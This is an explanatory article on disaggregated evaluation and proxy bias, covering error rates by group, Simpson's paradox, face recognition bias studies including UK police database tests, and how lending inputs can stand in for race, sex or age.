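# Disaggregated evaluation and proxy bias: how algorithmic systems with good average results disadvantage particular groups

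## Scores, error rates and groups

Disaggregated evaluation checks whether an algorithmic system works as well for some people as for others. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. It can reveal problems such as proxy bias, which arises when a system uses one thing as a stand-in for another. For example, a ZIP code can stand in for race, and the money spent on a patient can stand in for how ill the patient is.

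Banks, employers, courts, police forces and welfare offices all use systems for which these questions matter. Most of these systems use facts already on file to predict something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay.

### From inputs to a decision

A lender, for example, has some inputs for each applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. Its system combines them into a score, which in the simplest case estimates the chance that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. A score of 0.2 means that about one in five people with similar inputs default, but the lender cannot tell from the score which of them will.

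The way of combining the inputs comes from training. Developers collect records of earlier loans, each with the inputs known at the time and the outcome that followed, and a learning algorithm searches for the combination whose scores come closest to those outcomes. The recorded outcome is the target. Write X for the inputs, and let Y be 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. With unlimited data, the ideal score would be

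r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of defaulters among all people with inputs x. Real systems only approximate this, because most exact combinations of inputs turn up too rarely in the records for anyone to count the defaults. And Y is only ever what somebody wrote down. For loans that is a fairly small worry, since a missed repayment is a missed repayment. "Good employee" or "seriously ill" has no such obvious entry in a database, so developers have to pick a recorded outcome to take its place.

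To get from a score to a decision, the lender needs a threshold. Suppose it earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on a default. Lending to a person with score r then brings in, on average,

(1 − r) × $1,000 − r × $4,000,

and this is positive as long as r is below 0.2. So the lender flags everyone at 0.2 or above and refuses them. If defaults became cheaper the threshold would rise, although no applicant's score had changed. The threshold therefore comes from a judgment about costs, and in this calculation the costs are all the lender's. What a refusal costs the applicant does not enter into it.

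### Counting the errors

The lender tests the system on 1,000 past applicants who all received loans, so it knows whether each one defaulted (lenders usually never find this out about people they refuse). Of the 1,000, 200 defaulted. The system flags 250 people, of whom 150 defaulted and 100 did not. It fails to flag the other 50 defaulters. The remaining 700 people did not default, and the system does not flag them.

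| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. The 150 flagged people who defaulted are true positives, the 100 flagged people who did not default are false positives, the 50 defaulters the system missed are false negatives, and the remaining 700 people are true negatives. "Positive" means only that the system flagged the person, which is bad news for a loan applicant.

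Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, which here is (150 + 700) / 1,000, or 85%. That is only five percentage points more than a lender with no system would reach by approving everybody. Such a lender would be right about the 800 people who repaid but would catch no defaulters.

The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the system flagged, here 150 / 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the same share among people who repaid, 100 / 800, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged people who defaulted, 150 / 250, or 60%.

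These measures are easy to confuse, usually because they have different denominators. The same 100 mistaken flags are 10% of all applicants, 12.5% of those who repaid and 40% of those flagged. A vendor could quote the first figure and a critic the last, and both would be correct. For a person who would repay, the false positive rate is the relevant measure because it gives the risk of a wrongful refusal, which here is one in eight.

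Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the lender lowers it so that the system flags 400 people, of whom 180 are defaulters, the true positive rate rises to 90%. But the system also flags 220 people who repaid, so the false positive rate more than doubles to 27.5%, precision falls to 45% and accuracy to 76%. At the costs above, the lender makes $500,000 under either threshold. Under the first, it earns $700,000 on 700 good loans and loses $200,000 on 50 bad ones. Under the second, it earns $580,000 and loses $80,000, but 120 more reliable borrowers go without a loan.

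Whether a false positive or a false negative causes the harm depends on what a flag leads to. In lending, a false positive hurts the applicant. In a hospital program that gives extra care to high-risk patients, a flag brings help, so the main concern is sick patients the system misses.

### Comparing groups

The measures so far describe everyone together. Comparing groups takes a little more vocabulary.

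The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. For the 1,000 applicants it is 20%, because 200 of them defaulted. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system recommends or approves, here 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. Two groups can differ in one rate and not the other, because the base rate describes the people (or at least the records about them) and the selection rate describes the system's decisions.

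A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Among loan applicants who score 0.3, for instance, 30% of the women and 30% of the men would default. A score can be accurate overall without being calibrated in this sense. If 100 applicants score 0.3 and 30 of them default, the score matches the overall default rate, but the 30 might be 10 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men. The women's default rate is then 20%, well below the 30% their score predicts.

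US lenders already have to do something close to a calibration check. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a federal rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires them to revalidate their scoring systems periodically. One method in the rule is to calculate the delinquency rate, the share of borrowers who have fallen behind, for each band of scores. The score in the example would pass this check if the lender ran it on all its loans together. The lender would have to run it separately for women and men to find the problem.

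### Protected groups, unequal treatment and unequal impact

A protected group is a category of people whom the law shields from discrimination. Legislatures choose these categories, and they differ from one statute to the next. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. In 1976, according to the CFPB, Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age, and also protected people who live partly on public assistance or who have used their rights under consumer credit law.

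Discrimination against such a group can take two forms. Unequal treatment, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means using the protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to treat people differently. A lender does this if it marks applicants down for being women, or marks down a neighborhood because of who lives there. Unequal impact, which they call disparate impact, means that a neutral rule has unequal results. For example, a minimum income for an overdraft will turn away more women than men wherever women earn less. A disparate-impact claim also requires that the practice lack a legitimate justification.

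The distinction between treatment and impact is reasonably clear for human decision-makers, at least on paper. Machine learning makes it harder to apply, because an algorithm can find a proxy for race that nobody chose or knows about. Under a rule the CFPB issued in April 2026, neutral lending criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that ground. The rule therefore seems not to prohibit a proxy that an algorithm found by itself. It also ended the "effects test", the regulation's name for liability for unequal impact.

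The bureau relied mainly on the text of the statute, which doesn't mention effects. It also feared that lenders worried about liability would start taking race or sex into account to keep their results even. Opponents replied that Congress had meant to cover effects, as the committee reports of the time indicate, and that liability for effects matters more as lenders come to rely on complex AI. The opponents seem right that a test of intention is hard to apply when the pattern came from training data. Whether the statute allows liability for effects is a separate question, which is now before a court. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the two organizations representing them.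 In employment and housing, by contrast, the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the main federal statutes.

### Measuring group by group

A system's list of inputs may reveal unequal treatment, but unequal impact exists only in the results, so finding it requires counting the results by group. The lender, for example, could draw up one confusion matrix for women and another for men and compare the rates. It is still more common to report an aggregate metric, a single figure computed over everyone.

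Medicine adopted disaggregated evaluation before AI did. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require drug companies to present safety and effectiveness data by gender, age and race, after finding that about half of the applications it reviewed lacked a consistent analysis of such differences. The requirement, set out in *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998), covered only data that companies had already collected. Researchers later applied the idea to commercial AI. The best-known example is the Gender Shades study, which tested three products that classify faces as male or female and found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) then proposed that developers publish such breakdowns with every model they release,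 both for single groups and for intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes.

According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), disaggregated evaluation is now a standard way to look for unfair bias in AI systems, but it typically requires the evaluator to know each person's race, gender or location. Barocas and colleagues set aside harms such as outputs that demean or stereotype people, because these are a different kind of harm from gaps in performance. Even for performance gaps, the result depends on design choices, and some measures of fairness conflict with one another.

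The lender's overall figures can hide large differences between groups. Its system is right 85% of the time, catches three quarters of defaulters and wrongly flags one reliable borrower in eight. Suppose that 80 of the 800 people who repaid belong to a minority, and that 40 of the 100 mistaken flags fall on them. Half of the minority's reliable borrowers then face refusal, compared with 60 out of 720, or about 8%, of everyone else's, yet the overall figures are unchanged. In a single batch of applicants, this might be bad luck. It is harder to explain how a system can pass every overall test and still systematically disadvantage the same group, even if nobody intended it.

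## How a good average hides a bad result for one group

The lender at the end of the last section turned away half of its reliable minority borrowers, yet its overall figures stayed the same because those borrowers were few. An overall error rate is an average that weights each group by its size, so a small group's results barely affect it.

### The weighted average

Suppose that everyone the system judges belongs to exactly one of k groups. Group g makes up a share p_g of the people, and the system is wrong about a fraction e_g of them. The overall error rate is then

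E = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ.

No term in this sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. That means p_g × e_g ≤ E for every group, and dividing by the group's share gives

e_g ≤ E / p_g.

Suppose a system has a 2% error rate for a majority of 9,500 people and a 30% error rate for a minority of 500. It makes 190 mistakes about the majority and 150 about the minority. Its overall error rate is 340 out of 10,000, or 3.4%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 96.6% accuracy. A buyer who knew only that figure and the minority's 5% share could work out that the minority's error rate was at most 3.4% / 0.05, or 68%.

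If a group's share of the people is no larger than the overall error rate, the overall rate puts no limit on the group's error rate. A system with 96.6% accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 3% of the people. The formula also works for other rates, provided the group's share is calculated among the people the rate covers. The lender's false positive rate covers only the borrowers who repaid. The minority made up 10% of them and the overall rate was 12.5%, so the lender could have refused every reliable minority borrower and still had the same overall rate.

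A very low overall error rate does give each group some protection. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a false positive rate of 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition in 2024–25, or three per million faces. Even if every false positive fell on a group that makes up 1% of those faces, that group's rate would be 300 per million, which is still low.

The shares in the formula depend on who happens to be in the test data. If the 10,000 people had been half majority and half minority, the same system would have had a 16% error rate and 84% accuracy. Rankings of language models have a similar problem. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 votes from a website where users compare the answers of two models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, and the models' ranking changed with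 the type of prompt. A novelist who picks the top model is therefore relying partly on programmers' preferences.

### Why training favors the majority

The average also affects which rule a system uses, because a learning algorithm usually searches for the rule with the lowest average error on its training data. Suppose there are two possible rules for the same 10,000 people. Rule A is the one above, with error rates of 2% and 30%. Rule B has a 4% error rate for both groups.

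| | Mistakes about the majority (9,500) | Mistakes about the minority (500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Rule B | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Training selects rule A because it makes 60 fewer mistakes in total. Rule B would make 130 fewer mistakes for the minority but 190 more for the majority. If the training data had included 5,000 people from each group, rule A would have made 1,600 mistakes and rule B still 400, so training would have selected rule B.

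In practice, the algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers instead of choosing between two rules, but the same calculation applies to each adjustment. A small group also provides fewer examples, so its patterns are harder to learn even when learning them wouldn't make results worse for anyone else. These problems don't always produce a gap. If the same inputs point to the same outcome in both groups, the rule that works for the majority also works for the minority. When the patterns differ, a flexible enough system can often learn them separately for each group.

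### Errors that cancel out

Calculating the error rate for each group does not always reveal the problem, because a group's own rate is an average as well. Imagine a system that judges equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, with these error rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| White | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

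A system can be wrong about one in five Black women and never wrong about white women, yet show no gap when an evaluator compares men with women or Black people with white people. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result.

One remedy is to check every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024, many with too few people for a reliable estimate. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group in a large family of groups can be computationally very hard, although they found that ordinary learning methods worked reasonably well on the real data they tried. Partial cancellation, as in the British police test described below, is fairly common, though exact cancellation like that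 in the table must be rare.

### Simpson's paradox

Averages can also mislead when two groups face different mixes of decisions. In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the 4,321 women. That looked like discrimination, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined the departments one by one, since it was the departments that made the decisions. The six largest have since become a textbook example:

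| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments and only slightly worse in the other two. They did much worse overall because they applied to different departments. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Across the whole university, Bickel and colleagues found about as many departments that favored women as favored men.

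At Berkeley the overall figures suggested a bias that most departments did not have. Overall figures can also hide a bias that exists within departments, which matters more for finding hidden failures. Suppose one department admits 80% of men and 70% of women, while a more selective one admits 30% of men and 20% of women. Of 100 men, 40 apply to the first and 60 to the second, so 32 + 18 = 50 get in. Of 100 women, 60 apply to the first and 40 to the second, so 42 + 8 = 50 get in. Both sexes have a 50% admission rate overall, although the rate for women is ten percentage points lower in each department. An employer can hide a gap in the same way by pooling its results across different jobs.

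Neither set of figures is automatically the right one. The department figures show how each department treated its applicants, but not why so few women applied to A and B or why the university had so few places in the fields women chose.

### Groups that nobody recorded

The gaps described so far can be found by comparing groups recorded in the data, but sometimes the data has no column for the relevant group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a system that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The system gave a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

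Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. Every collapsed lung in the data set had the same label, whether or not the patient already had a drain. When the researchers scored the two groups separately, the system got 94% on patients with a drain and 77% on those without. It had apparently learned in part to recognize the tube. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the system did worse on the patients who stood to gain most from it.

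The researchers call this kind of variation within a single recorded category "hidden stratification". A breakdown by sex, age or race could easily miss it, because every such group includes untreated patients. To find it, someone has to suspect the difference and go back to label the images, or look for clusters of similar errors and work out what the cases have in common.

### Face recognition since 2018

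In the Gender Shades study, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled each by skin type and sex. They then tested sex-classification products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on the photographs. Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time overall, but its error rate was zero for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women, 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

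Darker-skinned women appeared in about 21% of the photographs, so errors on their photographs made up 0.21 × 20.8, or 4.4, of the 6.3 percentage points of overall error. The other two products had error rates of almost 35% for this group. The industry's usual tests would have made such a failure look smaller, because about 80% and 86% of the people in two existing collections of test photographs had lighter skin. The companies reduced these errors fairly quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested newer versions in *Actionable Auditing*, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft and 17% at IBM.

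Police, however, use systems that recognize people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. Recognition can be one-to-one, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, or one-to-many, which searches a database for the person in a photograph. Both kinds of system compute a similarity score and report a match if the score is above a threshold.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms for demographic differences. False positive rates, which measure how often an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, which measure how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person, often varied by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs, false positives were most common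 for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, but several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces. This is consistent with algorithms working better for the groups most common in their training data, although NIST did not test for causes.

Press accounts tended to shorten these results. According to ExecutiveGov's *House panel asks DHS to shed light on face recognition*, for example, Asian and African American people were 10 to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white people. That range describes differences across many algorithms, which varied a lot. In searches of 1.6 million US mugshots, NIST found more false positives for African American women, but not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, according to the NIST announcement reproduced in Price's *New NIST Study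 Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019).

Defenders of facial recognition based their reply on this point. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, considers the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms. At thresholds that produced one false match per 10,000 comparisons for white men, more than half of these algorithms produced three or fewer for Black men, Asian men and white women. At another threshold, seven of the top algorithms had no gap between these four groups. Neither comparison includes Black women, the group with the most false positives in the mugshot searches. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* does include them in one example, where the false match rate was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. The association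 emphasizes that all of these rates are tiny, which is true, but the rate for Black women is still ten times the rate for white men.

Algorithms have improved since then, but the gap has not closed entirely. The table of group differences in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* dates from March 5, 2025. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), that month's best-performing algorithm wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. CaraComp, a software vendor, credits the figure to the Federation of American Scientists. The ratio compares two extremes out of many groups and doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would be about one in 28,000.

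Whether such a rate is small depends on the use. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveler, so even a false match rate of 0.1% would rarely matter to an honest traveler. A search of 19 million photographs makes 19 million comparisons, so it would return about 1,900 wrong people at a rate of 0.01% and about 19,000 at 0.1%. No police force could work with lists that long, so a search needs a much stricter threshold or a cap on the number of candidates. The reply about top algorithms therefore has to hold for the algorithm that a force runs, at the setting it uses.

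### The UK police database search

The UK's Police National Database holds roughly 19 million custody photographs, taken when the police detain someone. Officers search it to identify people in images from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this system reports around 25,000 searches a month. It also reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches overall if that person is in the database.

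The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, recruited 401 people, mostly actors and extras, along with some teenage police cadets. It collected several kinds of photographs of them, including selfies and outdoor shots, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and white).

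With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With so few failures, the results could hardly differ between groups. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the right person is absent, so the laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. The false positive rate here is the share of these searches that returned anyone above the threshold.

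| Threshold | Right person found, everyone | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
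| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. Black women were 15% of the participants, so they contributed about 1.5 of the 2.7 percentage points. Rates by race or gender alone also hid differences within each group. The 5.5% rate for Black people as a whole overstated the risk for Black men, whose rate was 0.4%. The 1.5% rate for men combined rates near zero for white and Black men with a rate of 5.3% for Asian men.

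Neither the laboratory nor the Home Office stated which threshold the police use. It is probably 0.80 or lower, because the headline figure is over 99%, and in the test the algorithm found 97.4% of people at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If so, the false positive rate for Black women at the police's threshold was at least about 10% in this test, and at 0.75 it would be nearly 40%. The Home Office described this as the algorithm being more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

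At a stricter threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives for any group, but the algorithm found only 87% of the Black people it should have found, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people. As the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's false positive rate to white women's falls from about 100 to about five, but the difference between the rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57. Someone who looked only at the ratio might think the system had become fairer.

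A false positive harms people in the database who happen to resemble the person in the searched image, because they may become suspects. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the image, so the group differences carry over to the people harmed, but those differences also depend on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, using the ethnic and sex mix of people arrested in England and Wales. The overall false positive rate had been 34% with equal numbers from all six groups. It fell to 13% because most of the people arrested were white men, although no group's own rate changed. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates. The laboratory noted that the choice of whom to search for can affect the result more than the algorithm's bias does.

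These percentages probably don't carry over exactly to real searches. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so a lookalike is more likely to be in it. It also has a different ethnic mix, and real images are often worse than the test photographs. The ordering of the groups is better established than the exact rates, because the laboratory found statistically significant differences between Black women and Black men, and between white people and the other two ethnic groups.

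### Old versions, loose settings and human checks

People encounter the face recognition algorithm that their police force bought, and forces can keep one for years. The British police were running a version released in 2020, which its maker, Cognitec, has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The British case may seem to support the defenders of face recognition, because this algorithm was far from the best available, but old algorithms remain in use. Grother, who presents NIST's test results, lists that as a risk alongside the large gains in accuracy.

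The choice of setting also matters. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, revealed that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint is understandable from an investigator's point of view, because a longer list is more likely to include the right person and the investigator can discard the rest. But it leaves out the harm to people wrongly on the list, much as the lender's threshold left out the harm to applicants. Outside scrutiny was also limited. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

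The Home Office's main defense is that no decision rests on the algorithm alone. A trained operator and then an investigator must check each candidate visually and look for other evidence. These checks should catch many errors, but the errors are hard to spot because any wrong candidate is someone the software found similar to the suspect. Face recognition systems are also often more accurate than people and tend to fail on difficult cases, so a human reviewer may be unable to correct them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

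The police inspectorate examined these checks and published its findings in November 2026. Forces had run 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, right or wrong, according to CaraComp. Inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on one too heavily and took inappropriate action. Officers had also searched with blurred images, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could become false candidates.

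The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a replacement algorithm as highly accurate and "without bias", and promises that forces can start using it in 2027. The ministry had earlier claimed only that the new algorithm can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation. The old algorithm could already do this for false positives, since the laboratory found no statistically significant group differences at a threshold of 0.85 and no false positives at 0.90. Whether the new algorithm treats people more equally will depend partly on the threshold that forces choose, and on whether they accept the shorter lists of suspects that a strict threshold produces.

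## Inputs that stand in for group membership

A face search algorithm works from a photograph, without a record of the person's race or sex, yet its error rates differ by both. Systems that work from forms and records can also pick up group membership. A lender that wants to treat men and women alike might take the obvious precaution of deleting the column for sex before training its system. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", or blindness. It often fails because the remaining inputs contain much of the same information. An input that reveals membership of a protected group, alone or together with others, is an input proxy.

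### How a system recovers a deleted attribute

A widely used data set of German loan applicants includes no single women who wanted to borrow for a car. Neither being single nor wanting a car loan reveals an applicant's sex on its own, but everyone in the data who fits both descriptions is a man. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example based on this gap. A system rates an applicant called Yahya as a good risk, and five facts are enough to guarantee that rating, including his marital status and the purpose of the loan. Sex is not one of the five, but every real applicant who shares them is a man, so Yahya has benefited from a rule that only men can satisfy.

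Sonna and Grastien also prove that, wherever an input proxy exists, one can write two systems that make the same decision about every real applicant even though only one uses sex. An auditor who only looks for sex in the list of inputs would object to one and pass the other. The pattern about cars may be an accident of a small data set, but a learning algorithm can use an accidental pattern in its training data as easily as a real one.

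Most inputs are less conclusive and only shift the odds that someone belongs to a group. Suppose that 20% of applicants belong to a minority, so the odds that a given applicant does are 1 to 4. If minority applicants are five times as likely as others to live in a certain ZIP code, the odds for an applicant from there are 5 to 4, a probability of 56%. If they are also eight times as likely to have that applicant's surname, the odds rise to 40 to 4, or 91%, assuming that surname and address are unrelated within each group. US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so the CFPB has used a formula of this kind to estimate race from surname and address when checking lenders for discrimination, as *Black Loans Matter* (2020) describes.

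A learning algorithm can find stand-ins for group membership without being given a formula. If the recorded outcome differs between groups, using a combination of inputs that separates the groups may well lower its error. Removing the best-known proxies may not help much. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) reports that the legal scholar Talia Gillis trained a model to predict race from the variables in US mortgage data and found that together they were more predictive than ZIP code.

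### Why an input predicts the outcome

Almost any input correlates with some protected group, so correlation alone does not make an input objectionable. An input can predict the outcome independently of group membership and also be more common in one group. It can predict the outcome only because it reveals group membership. Or someone can choose it to disguise a decision based on group membership.

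A made-up example shows how an input can predict without having any connection to the outcome. A lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 10% will default, and 100 from group B, of whom 30% will. A certain supermarket serves 80 of the A applicants and 20 of the B applicants. Where people shop makes no difference to whether they repay:

| Default rate | Shop there | Shop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
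| Group A | 10% | 10% |
| Group B | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 14% | 26% |

A lender that sees only the bottom row will find the supermarket a useful predictor. If it refuses everyone with a risk of 20% or more, it will turn away everyone who shops elsewhere, which is 80% of group B and 20% of group A.

An input that works only by revealing the group should stop predicting once the group is held constant, as it does in the first two rows of the table. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) applied this test to **credit scores**, using a national sample of credit records matched with data on race and age. As Kumar and colleagues recount, the Board concluded that the inputs to credit scores were not proxies for race by this definition. That puts credit scores mainly among the inputs that predict for reasons other than group membership, but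 they can still disadvantage particular groups. On the Board's model, which scored people from 0 to 100, Black people averaged 28.3 points less than non-Hispanic white people. A missed payment can predict default in every group and still be more common among people with few savings.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the Board's test suits linear models, where each input has a single weight. In more complex models, researchers disagree about how to measure what one input contributes. The test also treats the recorded outcome as accurate. If arrests partly reflect where the police patrol, the test will pass an input that predicts patrols.

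**ZIP codes** can fit any of the three descriptions. A car insurer can cite theft and traffic, which make some areas costlier for drivers of every race. For a lender that already knows an applicant's income, debts and payment history, the ZIP code, like the supermarket, might add only information about race. US lenders once marked out neighborhoods where people of color lived and refused to lend there, a practice known as redlining.

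Statistics cannot show whether an input was deliberately chosen as a proxy for group membership, because two lenders could run identical models and only one of them might have chosen the ZIP code for its racial makeup. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, therefore lists deliberate discrimination separately from the ways discrimination arises unintentionally. People who choose a proxy deliberately need not have a hostile motive. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical university committee that may no longer consider race and so picks applicants by ZIP code, high school and parents' income to keep its student body diverse.

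**Length of credit history** is a harder case, because nobody aged 25 can have a 20-year-old account. Some measures of it correlate more closely with age than any input correlates with repayment. When the Federal Reserve Board dropped the average age of a person's accounts from its model for people with clean credit files, the average score of those under 30 rose by 5.4 points. The gap between them and people over 61 shrank by about a quarter, so the input appears to penalize people for being young.

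But economists working with the same data also refitted the model with age held constant, and young people's scores fell. This could happen if, among people with equally old accounts, older borrowers repaid slightly less reliably. A model that ignores age would then give long histories too little weight, which would help young people. So the input did partly stand in for age, but this raised young people's scores, even though the input's overall effect was to lower them.

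### Measuring what an input reveals

Lenders have screened inputs for decades without settling on a method. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about the practice in the US. Reviewers typically ask whether an input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and then whether it is "highly correlated" with a protected group. Many institutions keep lists of inputs marked green (allowed), red (prohibited) or yellow (needing further analysis).

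Correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line on a scale from −1 to 1, can be misleadingly low. None of the 19 inputs in the Federal Reserve's model had a correlation above 0.1 with any racial group, although the average scores differed by 28 points. Mutual information, a common alternative, measures how much knowing an input reduces uncertainty about group membership, and it also detects relationships that are not straight lines. Both measures average over everyone, so they can miss an input that strongly indicates group membership for only a few people.

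Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, uses artificial data on 10,000 people, 20% of whom belong to a group, to show that an input can reveal some people's membership even when its correlation with membership is low. In one case, about 100 people have a rare characteristic, and 92% of them are group members. The characteristic is strong evidence of membership for those who have it, but it doesn't help identify the other 1,900 or so members, and the correlation is only 0.19. In another case, members cluster in one narrow range of a numerical input. They make up 91% of the people in the tenth of the input where they are most concentrated, but the correlation is 0.02.

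Sharma's alternative is to look only at the most revealing part of an input. The tester divides its values into regions, calculates the group's share of the people in each region, and takes the highest share. If Z = 1 means that a person belongs to the group and R is a region of the input X, the input counts as a proxy when

max over R of P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T.

The difficulty is choosing the threshold T. A cut-off of 95% for every group sounds even-handed, but it demands very different amounts of evidence. By Bayes' rule,

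odds of membership within the region = B × odds of membership overall,

where B, the strength of the evidence, is how many times as likely members are as non-members to fall in the region. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. For a group that makes up half the population, the overall odds are 1 to 1, so B must be 19. For a group that makes up 3%, the overall odds are 3 to 97, and B must be 19 × 97 / 3, or about 614. For a group that makes up 80%, they are 4 to 1, and 4.75 is enough. An input could therefore give away members of a small minority far more clearly than members of the majority and still pass.

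Sharma fixes B instead and calculates a cut-off for each group. If the group's share of the population is π, the cut-off is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

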